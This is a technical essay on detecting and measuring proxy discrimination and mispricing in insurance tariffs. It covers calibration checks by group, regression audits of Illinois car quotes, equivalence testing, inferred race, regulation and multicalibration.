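Suppose two customers each have an expected cost of €200, with no proxying in the estimate. The profit-maximising price is €220 for a customer in a segment with a price elasticity of 11, and €250 for one in a segment with an elasticity of 5. This can create a price gap between groups even if the insurer doesn't know anyone's sex or ethnicity, as long as one group shops around less and some permitted characteristic predicts who shops around less. *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) distinguishes price differences based on risk from those that are not, and the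 €30 difference here is not based on risk.

Competition can also introduce proxying into a price that had none. Two health insurers might have the same number of smokers and the same cost for each kind of customer as in the health portfolio. At the first, 85% of the smokers are women, and smokers pay €229. At the second, smoking is unrelated to sex, 45% of the smokers are women, and smokers pay €200. If the first insurer's smokers all move to the second, women make up about 65% of the second insurer's smokers, whose average cost rises to €215. It then loses €15 a year on each smoker until it raises its price, although neither insurer has changed its pricing method.

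Pricing can also be fair within each insurer's portfolio but unfair across the market. Suppose two insurers of equal size each charge all their customers a single price, €200 at one and €300 at the other. Neither treats women and men differently. But if women are 20% of the customers at the cheaper insurer and 80% at the more expensive one, women pay €280 on average and men €220. This problem is called selection bias. An insurer's customers are not a random sample of the people who need insurance, so a test of its portfolio can miss differences in who becomes a customer.

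Insurers influence that mix. In Europe they may still aim advertising at one sex, and Frees and Huang describe redlining, an older American practice in which insurers stayed out of districts with many Black residents. Someone who is never offered a policy does not appear in any comparison of premiums.

### Who buys more and who leaves

Insurers object to bans mainly because of adverse selection. When overcharged customers leave and undercharged ones buy more cover, the average cost of the remaining customers rises. The insurer may then raise its price, which leads more of the overcharged customers to leave.

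The size of this effect depends on how many people leave as well as how much they overpay. Smoking men in the health portfolio have the strongest reason to leave because they overpay by €63, but there are so few of them that losing them all would raise the price for smokers only from €229 to €241. Non-smoking men overpay by just €16, but if half of them left, the price for non-smokers would rise from €176 to €185. That increase is nearly as large and would affect many more people.

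They also need somewhere to go. Liability insurance is compulsory for German drivers and the European ban applies to every insurer, so a young woman who now overpays cannot find a sex-based price elsewhere. She can drop optional cover or stop driving. Life insurance leaves more room for selection, because people can do without it and the expected price changes were large. Life Insurance International reported forecasts by the consultancy Oxera that women in Spain and Poland would pay about 40% more for life cover and men about 13% less. In the Czech Republic the figures were 60% more and 17% less. (If total premium income stays the same, both pairs of figures imply that women buy only about a third of the cover, so the common price ends up close to what men paid before.)

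The clearest observed case comes from German health insurance, where some people can choose between a private and a public system. Private insurers charge according to health risk, while public contributions depend on income. A ban on gender-based pricing made private insurance relatively cheaper for women and more expensive for men. *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* uses data from a long-running German household survey and finds that women became more likely, relative to men, to switch from public to private insurance. Since women have higher health costs on average, this implies a more expensive mix of customers for private insurers and a cheaper one for the public system.

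Contrary to the other half of the prediction, the ban had no effect on the difference between men and women in moves from private back to public insurance. One possible reason is that the ban covered only new contracts, so men who already had private insurance could keep their old prices and had no new reason to leave.

Evidence from overall price levels is harder to interpret. Aseervatham and colleagues cite Oxera's finding that unisex car premiums in Belgium and the Netherlands were higher than the weighted average of the separate premiums for women and men, and older reports that car premiums rose after bans in Montana and Michigan. Adverse selection would produce such increases, but so would the cost of changing computer systems or a safety margin added by insurers unsure what mix of customers to expect. In Britain premiums fell after the ban, but Fitch thought the ban had little to do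 with the fall.

Some researchers doubt that adverse selection is a serious threat. Aseervatham and colleagues cite Siegelman, who considers it exaggerated, and Hemenway, who argues that favourable selection is equally likely. Cautious people may both buy more insurance and have fewer accidents, in which case the customers most willing to overpay are also the ones an insurer would most like to keep.

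## How is mispricing within groups detected?

The British and Californian figures compare prices, so they cannot show whether any group pays too much or too little relative to its claims. An insurer can check this in its own portfolio if it has claims records and knows or can estimate each customer's group, for example by inferring race from names and addresses.

### Sorting policies by premium and group

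The check has four steps:

1. Sort the policies by premium per policy-year and cut the list into bands, often ten. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, prefers bands with equal exposure to bands with equal numbers of policies, so that each holds roughly the same amount of information.
2. Split each band by group.
3. In each of the resulting cells, add up the claims, subtract the premiums and divide by the policy-years.
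4. Plot the results, with the premium bands along the bottom and one line for each group.

The third step estimates the conditional bias by computing Σ w(Y − π) / Σ w over the policies in a cell, where w is a policy's exposure and Y is its claims per policy-year. The smoking men in the health portfolio had €4,000 of claims and paid €5,503 in premiums over 24 policy-years, so their estimated bias is −€63 per policy-year. The premium π has to exclude expenses and profit, or every group will seem to overpay.

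Weighting by exposure can greatly change the average claim frequency. Suppose one policy runs for a year without a claim, and another ends after three months with one claim because the car is written off. Their claim frequencies are 0 and 4 a year, so the simple average is 2. The exposure-weighted average is 0.8, because the two policies had one claim in 1.25 policy-years. Wüthrich points out that accidents often end policies early, so the simple average can be badly wrong. If such cancellations were more common in one group, the simple average would also distort the comparison between groups.

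If a tariff has no mispricing, the lines on the plot stay near zero. If all the lines slope upwards, expensive policies are underpriced for every group. Gaps between the lines indicate mispricing between groups, and lines that cross mean that a group underpays at some premium levels and overpays at others.

### Why two other checks can pass

An example from Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, has three kinds of customer. Half the customers are of type A and cost 2 each, a quarter are of type B and cost 6, and a quarter are of type C and cost 10. The insurer charges A 2 and charges both B and C 8. If we suppose that every B is a man and every C a woman, three checks give these results:

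| Check | Premium | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 5 on average | 5 on average |
| Autocalibration | 2 and 8 | 2 and 8 |
| By group, among those paying 8 | 8 for both sexes | 6 for men, 10 for women |

As with the smokers, the two groups' errors cancel, and only the third check keeps them apart.

Actuarial practice once included part of this check. Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin (2021) recall in *Autocalibration and Tweedie-Dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* that North American actuaries in the 1960s required premiums to match past claims in total and for each level of the important risk factors, including sex. Some generalized linear models, such as the Poisson model with a log link, produce this match automatically for every categorical factor they contain. Boosted trees and neural networks generally do not, and even a Poisson model no longer guarantees the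 match for sex once the insurer removes sex from it.

### Could the smokers' gap be chance?

The calculations so far have treated the averages in the four cells of the health portfolio as true expected costs. With real data, some gap would appear in every cell by luck alone. The hypothesis to test is

E[Y | π, S] = E[Y | π]

which statisticians call conditional mean independence. It is the weak form of sufficiency, and it asks slightly less than zero conditional bias. An insurer that overcharged everyone by 10% could satisfy it, because the groups would still cost the same at each premium.

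The test can be done by hand here, treating the 36 claims by smokers as fixed. If sex makes no difference among smokers, each claim comes from a woman with probability 133/157, which is women's share of the smokers' exposure. With n claims and a share q, the expected number of claims from women is nq, with a variance of nq(1 − q).

| | Women's claims | Expected | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
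|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 | 30.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Non-smokers | 28 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Both | 60 | 53.5 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Even if sex made no difference, about 16% of portfolios would show a gap of at least 1.4 standard deviations in one direction or the other. Statistical significance at the usual 5% level requires a gap of 1.96 standard deviations, so these data do not prove that women underpay. The evidence that smoking men overpay by €63 is weaker still, because the standard deviation of that estimate is €90. Smoking men had four claims, and they would have four or fewer about a third of the time by chance alone.

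The data also do not prove that the tariff is right. If the true gap were equal to the observed one, 1.42 standard deviations, a test on 589 policy-years would detect it only about 29% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the expected gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. The expected gap grows in proportion to exposure, while its standard deviation grows with the square root of exposure, so the insurer needs (2.80 / 1.42)² = 3.9 times the exposure, or about 2,300 policy-years.

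### One total, many cells or no bands at all

When women underpay in every band, adding up their gaps across bands gives the test the best chance of detecting it. The test fails when women underpay in some bands and overpay in others, because the gaps cancel. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in a general method that correlates the part of claims the premium doesn't explain with the part of group membership it doesn't explain.

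The insurer could instead square each band's gap, measured in standard deviations, and add the squares. This detects gaps of either sign but needs more data. For the smokers and non-smokers, the probability of a result this large by chance rises from 16% to 37%, and the exposure needed for an 80% chance of detection rises from 3.9 to 4.8 times the original. If the same overall gap were spread evenly over ten bands, this test would need about twice the exposure of the simple total.

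Looking for the worst cell on the plot raises the risk of a false alarm. Two groups and ten bands give ten separate comparisons, because within a band the men's gap mirrors the women's. Testing each band at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction is to test each band at the 0.5% level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations.

Wide bands can hide errors that cancel out within them, and narrow bands are noisy. Wüthrich compares 10 and 100 bands on a simulated portfolio of 100,000 policy-years and finds more scatter with 100. Gatti warns that the result can depend largely on where the analyst draws the boundaries, so it is safer to set them before looking at the claims. Smoothing avoids hard boundaries by averaging over policies with similar premiums, but Wüthrich notes that it is often hard to tell whether a wiggle in the resulting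 curve is mispricing or noise.

Some tests don't use bands. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) sorts cases by predicted probability and keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions within each subpopulation. This reveals long runs of errors in one direction, wherever they begin and end. The method is for yes/no outcomes, such as whether a policy had any claim.

Lundborg and colleagues propose using the data to choose which deviation to test for. In insurance, this would mean estimating from half of the policies how group membership changes expected claims at each premium, then testing on the other half whether claims deviate in that pattern. This replaces many comparisons with one, and because the two halves are separate, the search does not bias the test. Gatti uses boosted trees in a similar way to test autocalibration.

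All these methods need some assumption about how claims vary with the premium. Lundborg and colleagues explain that when the variables are continuous, a test that is valid under every possible form of the hypothesis can detect a violation no more often than it raises false alarms. In insurance, the reason is that hardly any two customers of a modern insurer pay exactly the same premium, so the analyst has to assume that a customer paying €310 is comparable to one paying €318. Analysts who group customers into premium bands make this assumption implicitly.

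*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) bases its tests on the common assumption that the premium ranks customers correctly by expected cost. But the health tariff charges a smoking man more than a non-smoking woman, although he costs €167 and she costs €214. If the insurer assumed that the tariff ranked women and men together correctly, it would rule out in advance the kind of error it is looking for.

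More elaborate methods are available, but an insurer may not need them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*, compare ten earlier tests on whether they can handle many variables, control the false alarm rate and detect small effects. Each falls short on at least one of these. The paper's own test does all three and can handle data as complex as images. But an insurer needs to test only a premium, which is a single number, against a group label. Delgado and Manteiga's 2001 test falls short only with many variables, so it may be good enough.

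### Workers' compensation claims by gender

Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, ran a simpler check by gender on 82,017 workers' compensation claims. They fitted several models to three quarters of the claims to predict each claim's final cost, and tested them on the rest. The figures below are actual minus predicted cost, so a positive number means the prediction was too low. The paper uses the opposite sign.

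| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every claim | +934 | −910 |
| Poisson regression | −105 | −20 |
| Boosted trees, corrected for overall bias | +191 | −286 |
| Linear regression on the logarithm of cost, uncorrected | +3,250 | +7,799 |

The last model's predictions are far too low for both sexes, because converting predicted logarithms back into money introduces a bias. Multiplying the predictions by 6.6 removes most of the error for both women and men. A large gap for one group may therefore come from an error that affects everybody, so it makes sense to correct the overall level before comparing groups.

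The Poisson model's gap was exactly zero for each sex on the data used for fitting. It had to be zero because gender was one of the model's variables, so such a model can fail this test only on new data. Fissler and colleagues add that all records from the same customer should go into the same part of the data, since otherwise the test set is not truly new.

These figures are each sex's total error divided by the number of all test claims. When Fissler and colleagues divide by each sex's own claims instead, the error is larger for women than for men, the reverse of the first comparison. The choice of divisor also matters in the health portfolio. The gap among smokers is €10 for either sex when divided by all smokers' exposure, but €11 for women and €63 for men when divided by each sex's own exposure. A group's own exposure is the right divisor for judging how that group fares.

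This is weaker evidence than a full band-by-group check. The models used each worker's gender as an input, and Fissler and colleagues compared the sexes overall, not among claims with similar predictions. They report no significance tests by gender. Their tests for the whole test set imply a standard error of about 360 for the average, so the gaps of 105 and 191 for women could easily be due to chance.

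### How much data is enough

Claim amounts are the main obstacle. In the workers' compensation data the average claim cost about 13,000, but two in five cost less than about 460. A few very large claims can decide which group looks expensive. The standard error of 360 implies that individual errors have a standard deviation of about four times the average claim. If claims in the health portfolio varied this much instead of all costing €1,000, the variance of women's total would be 1 + 4² = 17 times as large, and so would the exposure needed:

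| | Policy-years for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Gap as in the health portfolio, equal claims | 2,300 |
| Half the gap, equal claims | 9,200 |
| Same gap, claims as uneven as in workers' compensation | 39,000 |
| Half the gap, uneven claims | 156,000 |

Large motor insurers have this much data in total, but perhaps not for a small minority. Testing the number of claims separately from their size helps, because counts vary much less. However, a test of counts alone will miss a group whose claims are equally frequent but more expensive.

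Guessing which group each customer belongs to also makes differences between groups harder to detect. If two groups are the same size and a tenth of the labels in each are wrong at random, the measured difference between them shrinks by a fifth, and the insurer needs over 50% more data to detect it.

### What claims records cannot reveal

The check measures a group's cost by its recorded claims, but the insurer's staff decide which claims to pay. Suppose they wrongly reject one in ten of the women's claims in the health portfolio, and the insurer then recalculates its prices from the records. Women's apparent underpayment falls from €24 to €15 a year. The tariff looks fairer to men, although women have suffered the same losses and received less money for them. Slow or grudging settlement could have a similar effect if it discouraged one group from claiming. Detecting these distortions would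 require comparing how the insurer handles similar losses from different groups.

Lines near zero on the plot do not rule out proxying either, because they would also appear if the permitted factors revealed every customer's sex.

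## How are prices tested for proxy discrimination?

Prices are easier to obtain than claims records. A regulator, a newspaper or a consumer group can request quotes for many customer profiles and compare them without seeing any claims records.

### The regression audit

The usual audit is a regression of the price on a set of legitimate rating factors and an indicator for the group:

π = a + γ·X + β·S + residual

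Here S is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, so β is the average price difference between groups among customers with the same X. Huang and Hooker use the term "conditional demographic parity" for the requirement that this difference be zero. Auditors often use the logarithm of the price instead, in which case a small β is roughly the proportional difference in price.

The result depends heavily on which factors the auditor can observe and accepts as legitimate. Under the unawareness premium in the health portfolio, smokers pay €229 and non-smokers €176, whatever their sex. An auditor who controls for smoking finds β = 0, while one without smoking data finds that women pay €23 more. If a tariff ignores S and the auditor controls for every factor it uses, in the same form, β is zero however much proxying the prices contain.

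### Comparing a coefficient with and without the group

Pope and Sydnor's 2011 framework, besides removing proxy effects, offers a way to find out which factor is the proxy. The auditor runs the regression twice, without S and then with it, and compares the coefficient on the suspected factor. If the factor was absorbing part of the group's effect, its coefficient changes when S enters. The size of the shift follows from the omitted-variable formula:

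φ − φ′ = β·d

where φ is the factor's coefficient without S, φ′ is its coefficient with S, and d measures how well the factor predicts S once the other factors are known.

The test's result depends on whether the regression explains claims or prices. With claims as the outcome, adding sex in the health portfolio cuts the coefficient on smoking from €53 to €22, which shows that smoking was partly a proxy for sex. With the unawareness premium as the outcome, the coefficient on smoking is €53 both times, because β, the coefficient on sex, is zero. The Federal Trade Commission used claims costs when it examined credit scores in 2007. Huang and Hooker use prices, as outsiders must. If the coefficient shifts in their version, a group gap remains after the controls and the suspected factor is correlated with the group. That is a reason to investigate, but it differs from the proxying in the smoker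 example.

### Thirty-four Illinois car insurers

Huang and Hooker applied both tests to quotes that ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published in 2017. The data cover 34 insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes, of which 104 have a population that is at least half non-white. Only the address varies between quotes. The customer is always a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. The average quote was 35.5% higher in those 104 zip codes than in the others ($482 a year compared with $356), while claims cost per insured vehicle was only 11.6% higher.

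The regressions controlled for that claims cost and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers still charged more in minority zip codes than in white ones of comparable risk. The gap ranged from $34 a year, or 9%, at Garrison Property and Casualty to $158, or 43%, at Metropolitan Property and Casualty.

Huang and Hooker's main argument concerns the margin of error around such gaps. The textbook standard error treats the residual as random noise, but a quote contains none, since the same profile submitted at the same moment always returns the same price. The residual is the part of the tariff that the auditor's simple equation fails to capture, such as territory or credit tiers. Uncertainty remains only because the auditor has quotes for some profiles and not others. Write rᵢ for the residual of quote i and s̃ᵢ for the part of its group indicator that the other factors do not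 predict. The two formulas for the variance of β are then

- textbook: (average of rᵢ²) / Σ s̃ᵢ²
- corrected: Σ s̃ᵢ²rᵢ² / (Σ s̃ᵢ²)²

The two formulas agree if the equation fits equally well everywhere. If it fits worse in minority zip codes, the textbook formula will usually understate the error. Huang and Hooker use a refinement of the second formula that gives more weight to unusual observations. In Illinois, the corrected standard error was between 0.69 and 1.78 times the textbook one, so no simple safety margin would have fixed the problem. The correction changed none of the conclusions about the price gap, because the gaps were so large.

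The coefficient shift was another matter. The variance of a difference between two estimates is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2·Cov(φ, φ′)

and standard practice, according to Huang and Hooker, drops the last term. But both regressions use the same prices, so the two estimates move almost in lockstep. Including the term made the standard error 92% smaller on average. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient on local claims cost fell by 12.5% when the minority indicator entered. That shift was 1.3 standard errors by the usual formula and 15.7 by the corrected one. The usual formula found a significant shift at none of the 34 insurers, and the corrected one at all 34. At 16 of them the shift also exceeded 10% of the coefficient, the threshold that Huang and Hooker chose for a substantial one.

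The finding that all 34 shifts are real is believable, but it adds less to the evidence from the price gaps than it seems to. Every insurer quoted for the same zip codes, so each insurer's shift is its price gap multiplied by the same number, d, which is about 0.09 based on the published figures. If the price gaps are real and minority zip codes do have higher claims costs, all the shifts must be real too.

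The 10% threshold is harder to interpret because it applies to the shift divided by the coefficient on claims cost. USAA Casualty is over the threshold with a gap of $35, while Metropolitan Group Property and Casualty is under it with a gap of $120. This is because USAA Casualty's prices rise by only about 0.07% for each 1% rise in local claims cost, compared with 0.28% at Metropolitan. I think the dollar gaps are a better guide to the worst offenders than the list of 16.

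The data have other limits, which Huang and Hooker acknowledge:

- The claims costs date from 2012 to 2014 and average over all drivers and insurers in a zip code. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, objected that they are a poor measure of what one insurer expects from one driver.
- The minority indicator describes the neighbourhood, according to the census, and not the customer.
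- The single profile may not be typical, and the auditors could not see every approved rating factor.

The first objection probably does not explain the whole price gap, because a gap of about 21% would have remained even if insurers had passed on the full 11.6% difference in claims cost. The data are good evidence that the same driver paid more in minority neighbourhoods than average local claims would explain. They cannot establish why, or whether any insurer overcharged minority customers relative to its own claims.

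### Making the insurer show that a gap is small

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no price gap between groups, and an insurer passes unless there is strong enough evidence of one. A small sample makes it easier to pass even when a gap exists. With a very large sample, an insurer can fail over a gap of a dollar or two.

Equivalence testing, which comes from the regulation of generic medicines, reverses the burden of proof. The regulator first sets a tolerance δ, and the starting assumption is that the gap is at least that large. The insurer passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. It fails if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise the audit is inconclusive. Three invented cases with a tolerance of $18.51, which is 5% of the average Illinois quote, show the difference:

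| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3 | $5 to $15 | Fail | Pass |
| $10 | $10 | −$6 to $26 | Pass | Inconclusive |
| $40 | $5 | $32 to $48 | Fail | Fail |

An insurer with acceptable prices may be unable to prove that they are acceptable. If the true gap in the second case is $10, the auditor needs about 8.5 times as many quotes for the insurer to have an 80% chance of passing. *Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), a version of their work written for actuaries, therefore recommends using the audit to direct further investigation, not to trigger penalties automatically. Where penalties do follow, it recommends setting the sample size beforehand.

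The method also puts a lot of weight on the tolerance. Huang and Hooker required the Illinois insurers to meet two limits, the 5% margin and a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, which they adapted from American employment law. All 34 failed. Applying each limit separately to the published intervals gives very different results:

| Tolerance | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of at most 5% of the average premium | 0 | 0 | 34 |
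| Price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 | 17 | 8 | 9 |

Half the insurers would pass if the ratio were the only test, which would allow a surcharge of up to $92 on the average quote of $370. Statistical methods can't be used to determine which limit is right.

### Distance from a price without proxying

With the insurer's claims data, a regulator can measure proxying more directly. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, first define which prices are free of it. Such a price has the form

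c + Σ vₛ · E[Y | X, S = s]

where c is a constant and the weights vₛ are the same for every customer, are never negative and add up to at most 1. The discrimination-free premium qualifies, and so does a flat price, for which all the weights are zero. The measure is the average squared distance from the actual price to the nearest price of this form, divided by the variance of the actual price. It runs from 0 for no proxying to 1.

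In the health portfolio, smoking adds €26.9 to a woman's expected claims and €7.2 to a man's, so a price without proxying can have any smoking surcharge from zero to €26.9. The unawareness premium has a surcharge of €53.4, which is €26.5 above that limit. Because the tariff has only two prices, the measure is (26.5 / 53.4)², or about 0.25.

This standard is lenient because it compares the tariff with the closest acceptable price. The discrimination-free premium has a surcharge of only €16, and measuring the distance from that premium instead would give 0.49. The measure can also miss proxying that makes a surcharge too small. If women were 40% of smokers instead of 85%, proxying would lower the surcharge from €16 to about €11, but the measure would be zero.

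Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to the motor portfolio with recorded ethnicity and found a value of 0.0028 for the unawareness premium, so proxying accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in prices. But it was concentrated among drivers aged about 20 in group 1, the group with by far the highest claim frequency. They also traced the proxying to individual rating factors. The largest contribution came from a factor, unnamed for commercial reasons, whose most common level applied to 61% of group 1 and to between 82% and 86% of every other group. A few factors had negative contributions, meaning they reduced the proxying. A regulator who deleted every factor correlated with ethnicity could remove some of these factors too.

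The measure works for any set of prices, even those from a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. But it requires an estimate of what each group costs to insure, so a newspaper could not run the test.

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, follow this up by splitting the effect of a change in one customer's characteristics. They write the price with two separate profiles:

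ν(x, x′) = Σ E[Y | X = x, S = s] · P(S = s | X = x′)

The first profile, x, determines the expected cost, and the second, x′, determines the guess about the customer's group. When both are the same, ν is the unawareness premium. If a non-smoker in the health portfolio takes up smoking, the price rises by €53.4. Changing only x raises it by €13, and then changing x′ adds the other €40. If x′ changes first, the new guess about sex adds €30, and changing x then adds €24 for the cost of smoking. Abootalebi and colleagues avoid choosing an order by changing both profiles together in small steps. In this simple case, that equals averaging the two orders, which attributes €18.5 to smoking itself and €34.9 to proxying.

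Abootalebi and colleagues tried the method on about 172,600 European policies, with gender as the sensitive variable. They changed one rating factor at a time for 1,000 customers and found a typical direct effect of 9.6% of the average premium and a typical proxy effect of 0.24%. The result is consistent with the German evidence that ordinary rating factors are weak proxies for sex. They warn against extending it to other portfolios or to ethnicity.

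### Inferring race from a name and an address

American insurers mostly do not know their customers' race, so auditors estimate it. Colorado's insurance regulator recommends a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which starts with the racial make-up of people who share the customer's surname, then adjusts for first name and address. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to a minority and the rest are white, so the odds that the customer belongs to the minority are 2 to 3. If members of the minority are three times as likely as white people to live in the customer's neighbourhood, the odds become 2 to 1. If the customer's first name is twice as common among white people, the odds fall to 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live.

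According to Huang and Hooker's summary, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) found that wrong guesses about race can hide a real disparity or create a false one, not just blur the difference between groups. An invented example shows how the error can go either way. Two districts have 1,000 customers each, and minorities make up 80% of the North and 20% of the South. An auditor labels everyone in the North as minority and everyone in the South as white, so one label in five is wrong.

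| How the insurer prices | True gap | Gap with inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the North pays $100 more | $60 | $100 |
| Minority customers pay $30 more in both districts | $30 | $18 |

In the first case, the auditor overstates the gap because the address determines both the price and the guess about race. In the second, the wrong labels make a real difference look smaller. Controlling for district would not help here, since everyone in a district has the same inferred race. Guesses that also use names can vary within a district, but the more they rely on the address, the less information remains after controlling for district. Huang and Hooker advise treating results based on inferred race as a diagnostic and checking how much the results change under other assumptions.

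### What regulators require

Colorado has gone furthest towards a numerical test. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. Life insurers have had to run a governance programme for such data and models since 2023, and the state extended this duty to car and health insurers in October 2025. The detailed statistical test comes from a 2023 draft regulation for life insurance, on which Huang and Hooker were still relying in May 2026. It has three steps:

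1. Regress approvals and premiums on inferred race, with a limited set of approved controls. A model passes if no race coefficient is significant at the 5% level.
2. If one is significant, check whether it exceeds 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium.
3. Compare the coefficients on non-traditional variables with and without race in the regression.

An insurer with little data can pass the first step whatever its prices are, which is the weakness that equivalence testing is meant to fix.

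A separate Colorado law on automated decisions is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 through rules from the attorney general. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also objected to the timetable. These rules cover consequential decisions in many industries and do not replace the insurance regulator's price test.

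New York relies on guidance, a circular letter that its Department of Financial Services proposed in January 2024 and issued in final form that July. Under the letter, insurers that use outside data or AI should check for disproportionate effects on protected groups, look for a legitimate explanation and search for a less discriminatory alternative. The January proposal listed several statistics for measuring disproportionate effects, but Huang and Hooker point out that it didn't specify whether to calculate them before or after controlling for legitimate factors. In the health portfolio, that choice determines whether the measured difference is €23 or zero.

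Other states are still drafting rules. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on 4 December that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI systems.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not car insurance, as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act sets no limit on price gaps between groups. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

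### When price tests and claims disagree

A flat price of €190 for everybody in the health portfolio would pass every test of prices described here, because no group pays more than another, no coefficient shifts, and the distance from a price without proxying is zero. Yet women would pay €37 a year less than their claims cost, and men €30 more. The best-estimate premium matches each group's claims exactly, but it fails the regression audit because it charges women €54 to €74 more than men with the same smoking habits. An insurer can also fail a test because it uses a genuine risk factor, such as mileage, that the auditor cannot see.

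Huang and Hooker report that in 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, proposed that Colorado stop comparing premiums and instead check whether race helps predict actual outcomes once the model's output is known. If both tests were applied to sex rather than race in the health portfolio, with enough data, the best-estimate premium would pass the council's test and fail Colorado's. If smoking counted as an approved control, the unawareness premium would pass Colorado's test and fail the council's. Adding sex to a regression of claims on that premium would cut the premium's coefficient from 1 to 0.41.

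## What does multicalibration require, and how is it achieved?

Multicalibration requires that, within every group, customers who pay the same premium have average claims equal to that premium. This is slightly stricter than the check the American life insurers wanted Colorado to use, which was whether race helps predict outcomes once the model's output is known. An insurer whose prices don't meet the requirement can use its claims records to correct them.

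### From loans to insurance

Multicalibration comes from a computer science paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which studied algorithms that predict yes/no outcomes, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Such an algorithm is calibrated for a group if, among the members it gives a 20% chance of repaying, about 20% do repay. A lender can meet this standard and still treat people badly by giving every member of a poor community the community's average probability. That probability is correct on average, but using it denies loans to members who would have repaid.

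Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated for a very large collection of overlapping groups, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes. The collection cannot contain all possible groups, because anyone who sees the outcomes can pick out people who did better than predicted, and many of them were just lucky. The requirement therefore covers only groups that the algorithm could have identified from the data beforehand.

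In theory, the amount of data needed depends much more on the precision required than on the number of groups. Under the paper's bound on sample size, going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the sample needed, while halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an example close to insurance, a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Multicalibration requires accurate predictions within each population, so the company should not lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to make the groups look alike, or rely on ancestry alone. However, the method takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it cannot repair unfair data.

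Denuit and colleagues introduced multicalibration to insurance pricing in March 2026. Their version allows any claim count or amount, not only yes/no outcomes. It also needs far fewer groups, because its only groups are the non-overlapping levels of one sensitive variable S.

### The definition and what follows from it

A premium π is multicalibrated with respect to S if

E[Y | π, S] = π

Multicalibration requires the conditional bias to be zero for every group at every price. Two properties follow, each with a one-line proof, because the overall average is the average of the group averages weighted by group size.

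Multicalibration implies autocalibration. Averaging over the groups that pay the same premium gives

E[Y | π] = E[ E[Y | π, S] | π ] = E[π | π] = π

The best-estimate premium, μ = E[Y | X, S], is multicalibrated. Each customer's expected cost given X and S is exactly μ, so the members of a group who share the same μ also cost μ on average:

E[Y | μ, S] = E[ E[Y | X, S] | μ, S ] = E[μ | μ, S] = μ

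An autocalibrated premium is not necessarily multicalibrated. The unawareness premium, for example, is autocalibrated but misprices both sexes. An autocalibrated premium is multicalibrated only if it also satisfies the weak form of sufficiency.

Premiums other than the best estimate can also be multicalibrated. Suppose the health insurer charged every woman €227 and every man €160, and ignored smoking. Each price would equal the average claims of the one group that pays it, so the tariff would be multicalibrated with respect to sex. Yet non-smoking women would pay €14 more than they cost, and smoking women €13 less. To rule out this trick, which the lender also used, the insurer would have to treat smoking women as a group of their own, which is why the original definition uses so many overlapping groups. Denuit and colleagues allow this by letting S combine several characteristics, such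 as disability and area.

Under a multicalibrated tariff, premiums match claims for each group at every price, so they also match for each group as a whole. Any such tariff in the health portfolio must therefore charge women €67 a year more than men on average, because women's claims cost that much more.

### Balance correction and multibalance correction

Suppose the health insurer starts from a tariff that is too steep, charging smokers €250 and non-smokers €170. Total income is within 1% of total claims, so raising or lowering all prices together would barely help. Charpentier and colleagues proposed balance correction, which replaces each premium π with E[Y | π], the average claims of everyone who pays it. Denuit and colleagues added multibalance correction, which replaces the premium with E[Y | π, S], the average claims of members of the customer's own group who pay the same premium.

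| | Original premium | After balance correction | After multibalance correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who smoke | €250 | €229 | €241 |
| Men who smoke | €250 | €229 | €167 |
| Women who do not smoke | €170 | €176 | €214 |
| Men who do not smoke | €170 | €176 | €159 |
| Typical distance from best estimate | €28 | €25 | €0 |

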